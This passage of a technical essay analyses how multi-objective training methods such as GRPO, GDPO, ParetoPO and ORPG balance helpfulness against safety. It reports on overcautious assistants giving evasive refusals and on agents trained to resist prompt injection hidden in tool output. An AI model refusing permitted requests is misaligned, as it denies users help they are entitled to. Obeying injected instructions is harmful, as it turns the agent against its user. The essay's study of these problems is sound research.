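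The ranking handles exact ties well. If a group contains both petrol and the spray, the spray ranks higher even when safety has no weight, so ParetoPO would keep improving the half-petrol, half-spray policy at which MGDA stops. With equal weights, B also gets a higher advantage than E in every group that contains both, so E should eventually disappear if the policy writes B often enough.

But if the group contains neither B nor E, nothing in it dominates A, the petrol response, which moves up to rank 1. In a group of A, C and D, the petrol response gets 1.5 and the bare refusal gets 1, although their weighted sums are equal. This is the same dominance resistance as before, but within the group instead of the evolutionary population.

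More objectives make the ranks less informative, as they do in evolutionary search. If scores on different objectives are independent and never tie, a group of eight responses has on average 2.7 undominated ones with two objectives, 4.5 with three and 6.7 with five.

### ParetoPO's theorem and experiments

The paper defines Pareto optimality by dominance, but for the tool-use task it calls an outcome Pareto-optimal if no other policy has both higher accuracy and higher efficiency, which is only weak Pareto optimality.

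It also claims that the second stage converges to Pareto-stationary points, but the proof establishes less. The proof's formal condition holds automatically wherever the expected update is zero. A policy that always recommends petrol meets this condition, because all the responses in every group are the same.

The proof also treats the expected update as the gradient of the average advantage in a group, which is a different quantity. Suppose a policy gives B with probability p and A otherwise. Leaving aside the small random noise that the proof adds to the scores, the average advantage in groups of eight is

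1 + p − p⁸.

This is highest when p is about 0.74, because a mixed group has two ranks while a group with only B has one. Training that followed this gradient would settle on a policy that recommends petrol about a quarter of the time. But the algorithm's actual update raises the spray's logit at every p between 0 and 1, so in this case the mistake is only in the proof.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models to solve math problems with a Python interpreter and to answer questions with a search tool. On the 500 math problems in MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ParetoPO answered 80.0% correctly with 0.9 tool calls per problem. A model trained for accuracy alone answered 77.8% correctly with 2.1 calls. When the researchers replaced the ranks with ordinary GRPO advantages, accuracy fell to 77.0% and tool use rose to 1.0 calls.

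ParetoPO was also better on both measures in most other comparisons. One exception was the 2024 AIME mathematics competition with the 7-billion-parameter model, where a rival method, OTC-GRPO, matched ParetoPO's 36.7% accuracy with 0.7 calls instead of 0.8. By these measurements, OTC-GRPO's policy dominated ParetoPO's.

The paper suggests that unnecessary tool calls add noise, so removing them can also improve accuracy. If so, the two goals conflicted less than helpfulness and safety often do, and the results provide little evidence about how ParetoPO handles a response like E.

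### Leaving conflicting responses unordered

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* introduces POLPO, which also learns from dominance but doesn't force every response into a rank. It is designed for tasks with several pass-or-fail checks, such as tests of a computer program. One response dominates another if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, POLPO leaves them unordered.

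For example, suppose three programs have these results on three tests:

- the first passes tests 1 and 2;
- the second passes only test 3;
- the third passes only test 1.

The first program dominates the third, but the second can't be compared with either. Three of the six possible rankings of the programs put the first ahead of the third. POLPO gives each ranking a probability based on how much more likely each program is under the policy than under a reference model. Training raises the total probability of those three rankings. The second program has no direct effect on the loss.

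Applying the same rule to the scores of A to E gives three comparisons: B beats A, E beats A, and C beats D. When all five responses start with equal scores in the ranking model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is +0.42 for both B and E, +0.5 for C, −0.83 for A and −0.5 for D. The spray and the petrol instructions with a shopping list therefore have the same gradient. Once the policy gives only B and E, no comparison remains and training stops. Unlike ParetoPO, POLPO has no weights to distinguish B from E.

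The paper acknowledges that a group without a dominating pair provides no signal. Such groups were common in its tasks, but nearly always because all the responses had identical results. In the coding tasks, at most about 1% of groups had different results but no dominating pair. A response that passes every check dominates every response that fails one, so a dangerous response can't remain undominated beside a complete solution in the way that E remains undominated beside B.

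In the FizzBuzz experiment with divisors up to 60, POLPO succeeded in all five runs for each of three pairs of target numbers, after about 96,000 to 100,000 programs on average. It could learn from comparisons between incomplete programs before it found a correct one. GRPO with the share of passed checks as its reward succeeded in three of five runs for two of the pairs and in one of five for the other.

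The failures for the pair 3 and 11 show how a weighted sum can hide a neglected objective. After 153,600 programs, the pass-rate version passed 98.07% of the checks on average but had only a 0.03% chance of handling the number 33 correctly, compared with 99.28% for POLPO. A program that treats 33 as an ordinary multiple of 3 still passes 59 of the 60 checks. Each check had a positive weight, so a correct program had the highest reward, but training often failed to reach it.

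The gains on language models were smaller. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model passed every test on 44.73% of problems with POLPO and 42.47% with the pass-rate reward. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 67.93% and 66.60%. A version that put the dominance comparisons into GRPO's usual update did worse than GRPO with either ordinary reward, so the comparisons alone don't explain the improvement.

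POLPO also didn't improve every objective. On math problems with extra formatting instructions, and with thinking mode turned off, the model trained with POLPO followed all the instructions in 81.4% of responses, compared with 55.7% for GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward. But it solved 26.9% of the problems, compared with 31.4% for GRPO. It did both in 21.4% of responses, compared with 20.2% for GRPO.

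*GPDPO* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds dominance comparisons to a method that averages the rewards and ignores any response that is above the group average on one reward and below it on another. In a group of A, B, C and D, the original method would ignore everything except B. GPDPO recovers the comparisons that involve ignored responses, here B over A and C over D, and adds a loss that makes the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

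One test counted a comparison only if the better response gained on every reward. In the wasps' nest example, this rule would discard both pairs, since B is no more helpful than A and C is no safer than D. Yet these are the comparisons that reveal a needless loss. In the experiment, which rewarded correct tool calls and longer reasoning, the stricter rule lowered accuracy from 64.99% to 63.48%. The difference is nine of 597 questions in a single run of each version, so it is weak evidence that discarding ties on one reward hurt accuracy.

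### Keeping every undominated model

A developer can also apply the dominance test to finished models, for example by scoring every checkpoint saved during training and keeping those that no other checkpoint dominates. Measurement noise makes this less reliable. Suppose one checkpoint always recommends petrol and another always recommends the spray. They are equally helpful, but if the graders are noisy, the petrol checkpoint will score higher on helpfulness about half the time, and the developer will then keep it even if it is much less safe.

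Relaxed dominance also helps here. If the standard error of the difference in helpfulness is 0.01, adding 2% of each score to the other would remove the petrol checkpoint about 96% of the time.

Evolutionary search can replace gradient training. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) used NSGA-II to evolve adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen language model. Each of the 50 generations had 32 adapters, scored for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. An archive divided the space of scores into 1,000 cells and kept at most one adapter in each.

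In the algorithm as listed, a new adapter replaces the one in its cell only if it dominates that adapter. An adapter with harmlessness 0.76 could therefore remain even if an adapter in another cell had the same helpfulness and honesty and harmlessness 0.95. Elsewhere, the paper describes a stricter rule, under which a new adapter could remove any adapter it dominates, even one in another cell. On average, 34% of the final archive had helpfulness above 0.82 and harmlessness between 0.75 and 0.85. These ranges don't show whether the lower harmlessness came with any extra helpfulness.

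Choosing an adapter for safety afterwards worked fairly well. The chosen adapter gave safe responses to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, a gradient-based method, and the two scored almost the same on a general preference benchmark. However, the same safety classifier guided the search and scored this test, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the classifier.

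Crowding distance, which Ishibuchi's group blamed for keeping resistant solutions, helped with variety. Without it, the adapters handled 70.0% of prompt types well, down from 82.5%.

Model merging combines the weights of several trained models into one, and searches for good proportions also use dominance. *MERGE3* (2025) searches with algorithms such as NSGA-II. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives safety and reasoning ability as an example of competing goals and notes that developers can choose among the resulting trade-offs afterwards. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) guides the search with a statistical model of past results, which gave a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons.

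The evolutionary problem carries over most directly to model merging, because merging searches compare whole models and don't use a safety gradient. A merge that scores slightly higher than the others on reasoning but far lower on safety can stay in the final set until the search finds another with at least as high a reasoning score. A developer who picks from that set by reasoning score alone would choose that merge.

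## Where do policies trained for helpfulness and harmlessness end up?

An assistant may be less safe than its developers hoped because making it safer would make it less helpful. It may instead be near the weak boundary, where it could be safer without being less helpful. Or it may fall short of any boundary, because another available policy is both safer and more helpful.

Experiments can only partly distinguish these outcomes. One better model is enough to show that a policy falls short. A needless loss is harder to find because, with two reward models and policies that can be mixed freely, a policy can be on the weak boundary only if it has the highest available helpfulness or safety, so the evidence must come from the ends of the trade-off curve. A real trade is the hardest to establish, since the definition covers every available policy and an experiment compares only a handful.

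### Evasive answers in 2022

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. The models recommended therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

The researchers tracked both scores while training a 52-billion-parameter model. Its harmlessness score rose to the upper tail of the scores in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness score stayed within the usual range. They concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The KL penalty probably didn't hold helpfulness back, because its coefficient was only 0.001 and they suspected it had very little effect.

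Bai's group blames the data. To score very well on hostile prompts, a model needs to do little more than recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that". Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the model learned what to avoid but not what an excellent response looks like. The group wanted a model that acts more like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

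If the negotiator's answer scores as high on harmlessness as the flat refusal, refusing gives up helpfulness without gaining any harmlessness, like choosing the bare refusal D over the cautious response C in the wasps' nest example. But the group's diagnosis points to unfinished training, and they partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They don't compare harmlessness before and after that change, so there may still be a real trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

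### Seven fixed weights in 2023

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts the weight on safety during training, with training on a fixed combination:

reward − ν × cost

"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports results for models trained with ν, the weight on harmlessness relative to helpfulness, set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each model's responses beat those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 and above, or 0.5 and below, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

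The results at the extremes roughly match the weights. With ν = 0.01, the best policy can incur up to 100 units of extra cost for one more unit of reward, so a very unsafe model could have traded a lot of safety for a real gain in reward.

The results at weights of 1 and 2 are more puzzling. If a policy exactly maximizes a weighted sum of two scores, with positive weights on both, no other policy can beat it on both scores. So if Safe RLHF really was better on both, either the fixed-weight runs stopped short of their optimum or GPT-4 judged the responses differently from the reward and cost models. Changing the weight during training might help find a better policy, but it doesn't expand the set of possible policies.

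Dai's group also tried conventional RLHF, in which annotators gave each pair of responses one overall preference label. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. The annotators balanced the two qualities implicitly when choosing a label, and they agreed with each other less often (61.65% of the time) than when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately.

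Later experiments haven't shown that adjusting the weight is always better. In the GAPO experiments, Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) ran another sweep of weights on a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, this time holding the KL divergence from the reference model fixed so that no policy could score higher merely by moving further from the reference. With single responses, the paper's own method couldn't beat the trade-off curve from ordinary training on the weighted sum. When each model wrote four responses and a selection rule kept the best, the paper's method moved the curve outwards. A developer who can sample several responses may therefore be able to avoid a trade-off that holds for single responses.

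### How a positive weight loses its influence

When every reward has a positive weight, the policy with the highest weighted total can't be improved on one reward without losing on another. But training has to find that policy from small groups of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average total from each response's total and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so it gives no signal when all the totals in a group are equal.

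*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calls a group reward-saturated when every response in it receives the maximum reward. The remedies it studies include adding deliberately incorrect responses to the group and replacing a coarse reward with a finer one. A safety grader that gives 1 to every acceptable response can also produce saturated groups.

GRPO also loses information by adding the rewards before normalising them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. If the first response passes neither test and the second passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. These advantages don't change if the second response passes both tests.

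The scale of each reward also matters. Suppose the helpfulness model in the wasps' nest example scores from 0 to 10, the safety model still scores from 0 to 1, and the developer adds the two scores. The table shows the advantages in a group with one response of each kind, under GRPO and two alternatives, GDPO and CorrGRPO. It leaves out GDPO's final rescaling across the batch.

| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Total | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
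|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, petrol | 10, 0 | 10 | +0.85 | −0.75 | +4.1 |
| B, spray | 10, 0.9 | 10.9 | +1.07 | +1.39 | +5.2 |
| C, cautious and partial | 3, 1 | 4 | −0.60 | +0.03 | −2.9 |
| D, bare refusal | 0, 1 | 1 | −1.33 | −0.66 | −6.4 |

GRPO at first makes petrol more likely, even though safety has a positive weight and the spray has the highest total. Once C and D are rare, petrol falls below the group average and training starts to make it less likely. If the run ends before then, the model could end up recommending petrol more often than it did at the start.

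GRPO's division by the spread of rewards can also help safety. Suppose a group has two petrol responses and two spray responses, all equally helpful, so their rewards differ only in safety. The safety weight cancels in the division, so petrol gets −1 and the spray gets +1 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. When responses tie exactly on helpfulness, GRPO therefore favors the safer ones just as strongly with a small safety weight as with a large one.

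This depends on the tie being exact. Suppose that scores again run between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0.01 on safety, and that petrol is replaced with E, which adds a shopping list to the petrol instructions. E totals 1.02 and the spray totals 1.009, so E now gets +1 and the spray gets −1. An error of 0.02 in the helpfulness model would have the same effect.

### Normalising each reward separately

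GDPO standardises each reward within the group, multiplies the results by the weights and adds them. It then standardises the totals across the batch. In the table, standardising each reward separately removes the effect of the tenfold difference in scale, so petrol's advantage becomes negative.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't recover everything that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues describe a group of three responses in which two pass only the first test and the other passes only the second. Each response's rewards total 1, so GRPO gives no signal, and they say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages on its own, but these cancel exactly when added with equal weights.

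The same cancellation happens when a response gives up a lot of safety for a little helpfulness. If a group contains only E and the spray, E is ahead by 0.02 on helpfulness and behind by 0.9 on safety. Standardising makes these differences equally large, so GDPO with equal weights gives no training signal, however many of each response the group contains. With slightly more weight on helpfulness, it trains the model towards E, the petrol response. GRPO with equal weights trains the model strongly towards the spray, because it keeps the 45-to-1 ratio between the safety and helpfulness differences.

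*GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent cancellation with the rule that GPDPO builds on, which drops any response above the group average on one reward and below it on another. It also weakens the update for a prompt in proportion to the share of responses dropped, so in the group of four the spray counts at only a quarter of the usual strength. In a group of E and the spray, it drops every response. But it treats a reward equal to the group average as neutral, so it still corrects an exact tie between petrol and the spray.

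GDPO's measured gains are in tool use, mathematics and programming, not safety. On a tool-calling benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Models trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation never learned the format.

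In the mathematics experiments, models were rewarded for correct answers and for responses of at most 4,000 tokens. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all five benchmarks and exceeded the limit less often. On AIME, GDPO's accuracy was 29.4% and 6.5% of its responses were too long, compared with 23.1% and 10.8% for GRPO. By these measurements, the GRPO policy was not even weakly Pareto-optimal, because the GDPO policy did better on both objectives. With larger models, GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate, though its responses exceeded the limit more often.

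One programming result looks more like a needless loss. On the CodeContests benchmark, the GRPO and GDPO models trained on three rewards both passed 65.6% of the test cases. The GRPO model's responses were too long 19.3% of the time and had bugs 3.9% of the time, compared with 15.8% and 2.5% for GDPO. Apart from rounding, GRPO did worse on two objectives and no better on the third. This doesn't show that its policy is weakly optimal, because another policy might beat it on all three.

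### When one reward is much easier

Both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum score for length within about 100 steps, while accuracy at first fell. To protect accuracy, the researchers lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 when training the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. These changes shifted the share of overlong responses on AIME by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

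They conclude that a model often concentrates on the easier reward regardless of the weights. This can happen even when training works, because the best policy for a weighted sum can stay the same over a wide range of weights, as in the wasps' nest example.

A conditioned length reward, which the model earned only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The change traded some control over length for accuracy, which the researchers cared about more.

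It isn't obvious how to apply this to an evasive assistant. In Bai's experiments, harmlessness was the easier reward, so the equivalent would be to give credit for harmlessness only when the answer was also helpful. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb would then earn nothing, unless the helpfulness score credited constructive refusals, as OpenAI's does. Giving credit for helpfulness only when the answer is safe avoids this problem, but it is a gate, so it allows ties.

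Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight on a reward as its average approaches the maximum. They point out that separate normalisation lets a nearly satisfied reward keep substantial influence as long as its scores still vary within groups. Their method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each weight by

(1 − s)^γ

where s is the average reward as a fraction of its range and γ controls the strength of the adjustment. In mathematics, it improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons.

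This adjustment could harm safety. Suppose average safety is 0.97 and average helpfulness is 0.6. With γ = 1, the weight on safety relative to helpfulness drops to 7.5% of its assigned value. In the group of four above, petrol's advantage becomes positive once γ exceeds about 0.22. But an average of 0.97 may mean that 3% of responses are dangerous, and a developer would probably want more pressure on those responses. The paper acknowledges that its method has no requirement to preserve objectives that training has already improved. Its tests covered mathematics and code, not safety.

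### CorrGRPO

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the number by which GRPO divides. With two rewards, the variance of the total is

σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the rewards and ρ is the correlation between them. A reward with a large scale dominates this expression. CorrGRPO replaces it with 1 + 1 + 2ρ, so only the correlation matters, and divides by the square root.

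In the table, the correlation between helpfulness and safety is −0.63. GRPO divides by 4.13 and CorrGRPO by 0.86, so every advantage, including petrol's, is about 4.8 times as large under CorrGRPO. Hu's group show that, for a given policy, CorrGRPO always keeps the direction of each group's gradient and changes only its size. It can therefore shift influence between prompts, but it can't correct the balance between petrol and the spray within one group.

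CorrGRPO also doesn't amplify the effect of a small safety weight as GRPO does. In a group with two petrol and two spray responses, helpfulness doesn't vary, so CorrGRPO divides by 1. With scores between 0 and 1 and a safety weight of 0.01, the advantages are ±0.0045, compared with ±1 under GRPO. The groups that show a needless loss of safety therefore have very little influence on the batch.

One of the paper's experiments does involve security. The researchers trained agents to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool output. They rewarded the agents separately for completing the task and for resisting the attack. The table shows results for 390 attacked cases from the AgentDojo benchmark, which also supplied the training tasks.

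| Model | Tasks completed, GRPO | Tasks completed, CorrGRPO | Successful attacks, GRPO | Successful attacks, CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 84.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 83.1% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.2% | 75.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% |

For each model, one method completed more tasks and the other resisted more attacks, so neither dominated on these two measures. This apparent trade rests on differences of only two to six successful attacks. On InjecAgent, a separate benchmark, attacks succeeded less often against all three CorrGRPO models than against the GRPO versions, with the rate falling from 13.5% to 6.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports only attack success on that benchmark, so we can't tell whether the extra security made the models less useful.

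### ORPG

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, provide the most detailed recent comparison for helpfulness and harmlessness. Instead of combining rewards or advantages, their method computes a separate gradient for each reward and then combines the two gradients as follows:

1. If the gradients agree, meaning that the angle between them is at most 90 degrees, ORPG starts from their sum.
2. It forms a second direction in which each gradient has the square root of its original length, so that the longer one dominates less.
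3. It moves the sum part of the way towards this second direction, further when the gradients agree more, and keeps the length of the original sum.
4. If the gradients conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and adds what remains.

With the paper's settings, the adjustment in step 3 is modest. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other and their cosine similarity is 0.6, the longer gradient's contribution falls from 9 times the shorter one's to about 7.1 times. Cosine similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

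ORPG can still improve a policy that recommends petrol half the time and the spray half the time, because the helpfulness gradient is zero there and the method follows the safety gradient. But if the policy mixes only the spray and E, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions and step 4 removes both. Training then stops, even though the spray scores much higher than E under equal weights. Gradients in a large network are unlikely to be exactly opposite, so this should rarely happen.

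The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 51,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A reward model scored helpfulness and a cost model scored harmlessness. Both were built on Qwen2.5-7B and followed the Safe RLHF design. Every method ran for 100 training steps with four responses per prompt, and ORPG used no KL penalty. The table gives average scores over three training runs on three sets of test prompts, and higher scores are better.

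| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| GD²PO | 5.168 | 6.458 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

ORPG beat every other method on both scores, so by these measurements none of the others was even weakly Pareto-optimal. Its scores also varied less between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.001 or less across three runs, compared with 0.07 to 0.09 for the plain sum.

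The helpfulness and harmlessness gradients support the same conclusion. For the plain sum, their average cosine similarity was 0.69 in the first third of training and still 0.52 in the last third, and the researchers recorded no conflicts. A small enough step along the sum of two agreeing gradients raises both scores, so these runs ended while both could still improve. Under ORPG, the similarity fell to 0.27 in the last third, and the gradients conflicted in 19% of updates. This is expected as a policy gets closer to the point where raising one score lowers the other, but it doesn't show that ORPG reached the boundary. With longer training, the other methods might have caught up.

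Only about half of the gain in harmlessness came from the new way of combining gradients. The plain sum scored 0.24 higher than GD²PO, and the full method added another 0.21. Unlike GDPO, both versions divide the two rewards by a common scale, so a large safety difference remains larger than a small helpfulness difference.

ORPG's harmlessness gain was also smallest on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that focuses on safety. Its score there was only 0.03 higher than the best score among GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO, compared with 0.76 higher on the Alpaca test prompts. Because the scores come from reward models, they may overstate the real improvement.

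The experiment by Fang's group gives strong evidence that common methods can fall short of the boundary. But because the group kept the reward weights equal throughout, the experiment doesn't measure the rate at which policies on the boundary trade helpfulness for harmlessness.

### A trend line that isn't the boundary

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a strong negative correlation between safety and helpfulness scores among agents trained with direct preference optimisation, though this does not by itself prove a real trade-off. The agents used tools to carry out 144 simulated tasks, such as changing a patient's medication or freeing disk space, and other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness.

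Plaut trained four models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on the average of the two scores. Across these versions, changes in safety and helpfulness fell close to a straight line with a negative slope (R² = 0.77). Training on both qualities together also gave results near this line, so it did not avoid the trade-off.

Yet better behaviour was possible on these tasks. Typically, an agent that gathers information and then acts safely scores 3 for both helpfulness and safety, and one that asks the user to choose between clear options scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The training data included such attempts, many from stronger models. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety.

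In the wasps' nest example, any policy that mixes the petrol answer with bare refusals has helpfulness and safety scores that add up to 1. Plotting several such policies would give a perfect negative correlation, but this would be misleading, because the spray answer, at (1, 0.9), lies far above the line.

Plaut's results probably belong with the policies that fall short, although a strategy that GPT-5.1 can carry out may not be available to a model with 8 billion parameters. Plaut argues that the good strategies aren't particularly complex, but notes that the combined training had much less data. The results may therefore reflect a limit of the models, the training method or the data.

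The order of training also mattered. Helpfulness training after safety training kept 84% of the safety gain, while safety training after helpfulness training kept only about 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain. A developer who tried only one order would misjudge how strongly the two goals conflict.

### Refusals that gained little safety

The clearest evidence of a needless loss concerns refusals. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B with two rewards. A reward for safety alone produced nearly perfect safety, but the model refused extremely often. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusals raised safety from about 60 to over 97, and plots from training show that refusals stayed under control as safety rose.

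This is close to what the theory predicts when helpfulness has no weight, since a bare refusal and a useful safe answer then earn the same reward. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a "nearly perfect" safety score may still be slightly higher than 97. If so, the refusals made the policy a little safer but much less helpful. Most developers would reject that policy in either case.

None of the experiments above added a small safety weight to a model trained only to be helpful, which would be the corresponding test for safety. The closest is the step from ν = 0.01 to 0.5 in Dai's sweep, but Dai's group measured win rates against the starting model and drew no conclusion about whether the first gains in safety reduced helpfulness.

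Several other projects have improved both qualities at once, which suggests that earlier models fell short of the boundary:

- *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that separate rewards for safety and helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and refusals than one general preference reward. It also mixed harmless and ambiguous prompts into training.
- *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) goes further by rewarding the model's reasoning and its final answer differently. The model learns to think through a risky request instead of shutting down early, while still giving a safe answer. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance among the open models of similar type and size that the researchers tested.
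- Yuan and colleagues also tested OpenAI's safe-completion and refusal-trained models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. With safe completions, safety improved on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and stayed about the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones.

In the OpenAI comparison, the automatic helpfulness score covers only responses that the grader judged safe. The two models may have given safe answers to different prompts, so this score can't measure exactly how much helpfulness changed on the same prompts.

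Production training can still look like a trade between helpfulness and harmlessness from one stage to the next. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that reinforcement learning raised the rate at which a model refused harmful requests by 8.3%, relative to its earlier level, and lowered the rate at which it complied with harmless ones by 10.5%. During a later stage, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% and compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%. If these changes compound, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests ended about 3.5% higher than it started, and its compliance rate for harmless ones about 1.6% lower.

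A larger version of the model used in safety training nearly halved unnecessary refusals under the same set-up, but did worse at refusing harmful requests. These figures don't show whether either model was on its boundary. The larger model may have stopped at a different balance between the two goals, or training may have missed better responses available to it.

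## What if a safety objective is not measured at all?

Every training rule discussed so far combines scores from reward models, so it can protect only the qualities those models measure. Developers don't have a reward model for everything they care about, and a quality without one has zero weight, no matter how carefully they set the other weights.

### A missing score

Suppose m reward models score policies, and one further objective, number m + 1, has no reward model. If a policy π is weakly Pareto-optimal on the m measured objectives, no policy is strictly better than π on all m of them, so none can be strictly better on all m + 1. So π is also weakly Pareto-optimal on the full list, even if its score on the unmeasured objective is the worst of any available policy.

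If π is fully Pareto-optimal on the measured objectives, any policy that dominates it on the full list must tie with it on every measured score. Otherwise that policy would dominate π on the measured scores alone. The loss on the missing objective is needless only if another policy matches π on every measured score and does better on the missing one. If no such policy exists, π is Pareto-optimal even on the full list, although it may have given up a lot of the missing objective for a tiny gain elsewhere.

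Both cases occur in the wasps' nest example if helpfulness is the only reward. Petrol (A) and the spray (B) both score 1. In a group with one of each of the four original responses, GRPO gives A and B the same advantage, +0.97, compared with −0.63 for C and −1.31 for D. Every mixture of A and B has the same average helpfulness, so the developer can't tell from the reward whether the model recommends petrol or the spray. If the model can also give E, the petrol instructions with a shopping list, E is the only optimum because it scores 1.02.

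### Indifference

When two responses tie on every measured score, the starting model and chance determine which one the policy produces more often. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio of petrol responses to spray responses.

Without the penalty, training can widen the gap between two equally rewarded responses. For a tabular softmax policy, the gradient on a response's logit is proportional to the response's probability, so the more common response gains faster. Suppose a policy recommends petrol 30% of the time and the spray 20%, and refuses the other 50%. If training follows the exact helpfulness gradient in very small steps, the policy recommends petrol 82% of the time and the spray 17% by the time refusals have fallen to 1%. If the spray had started at 30% and petrol at 20%, the final shares would be reversed.

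So indifferent training can make a model more dangerous or less dangerous, depending on where it starts.

### Competition for resources

An unmeasured objective is in more danger when it needs a resource that the measured objectives also need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a goal that includes only some of them. The person benefits from more of any attribute, but increasing one uses up a limited shared resource. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

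Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on a measured attribute, and score better.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four values: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose diversity and well-being start high, no value can fall below zero, and the designers reward only revenue plus engagement quality. The starting values in the table are invented.

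| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The measured total rises throughout, while the full total rises to its maximum and then falls below where it started.

The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be as large as we like. For any given level of value, the possible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This happens, for example, when each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resource it uses. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being can't go below zero.

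The final state in this model is always Pareto-optimal on the full list of objectives, because the resource limit binds there and raising diversity means lowering something else. But raising diversity from 0 to 1 would lower the measured total by only 0.07, and raising it to 0.1 would lower the total by only 0.0007. The ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the increase in diversity approaches zero, so the final state isn't properly efficient in Geoffrion's sense.

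When safety has no effect on the measured objectives, training can leave a policy that is weakly Pareto-optimal but not Pareto-optimal, as with A. When safety competes with those objectives, training pushes the policy towards giving up a lot of safety for a small measured gain, as with E, whatever the starting model tends to do.

Language-model experiments suggest that how strongly helpfulness competes with safety varies. In the GAPO experiments, training only for helpfulness sharply reduced harmless responses, which looks more like competition than indifference. But in Plaut's experiments with agents, most of an earlier safety gain remained after helpfulness training.

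### Remedies for an incomplete goal

The simplest remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any gain on the measured attributes is then a real gain. But it is difficult to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

A KL penalty is a rough substitute for measuring safety, since it limits how much the model's responses change overall. Suppose a reference model gives only two responses, the spray and E, equally often, and training rewards only helpfulness. The best policy still shifts towards E, giving it 55% of the time with β = 0.1 and 88% of the time with β = 0.01.

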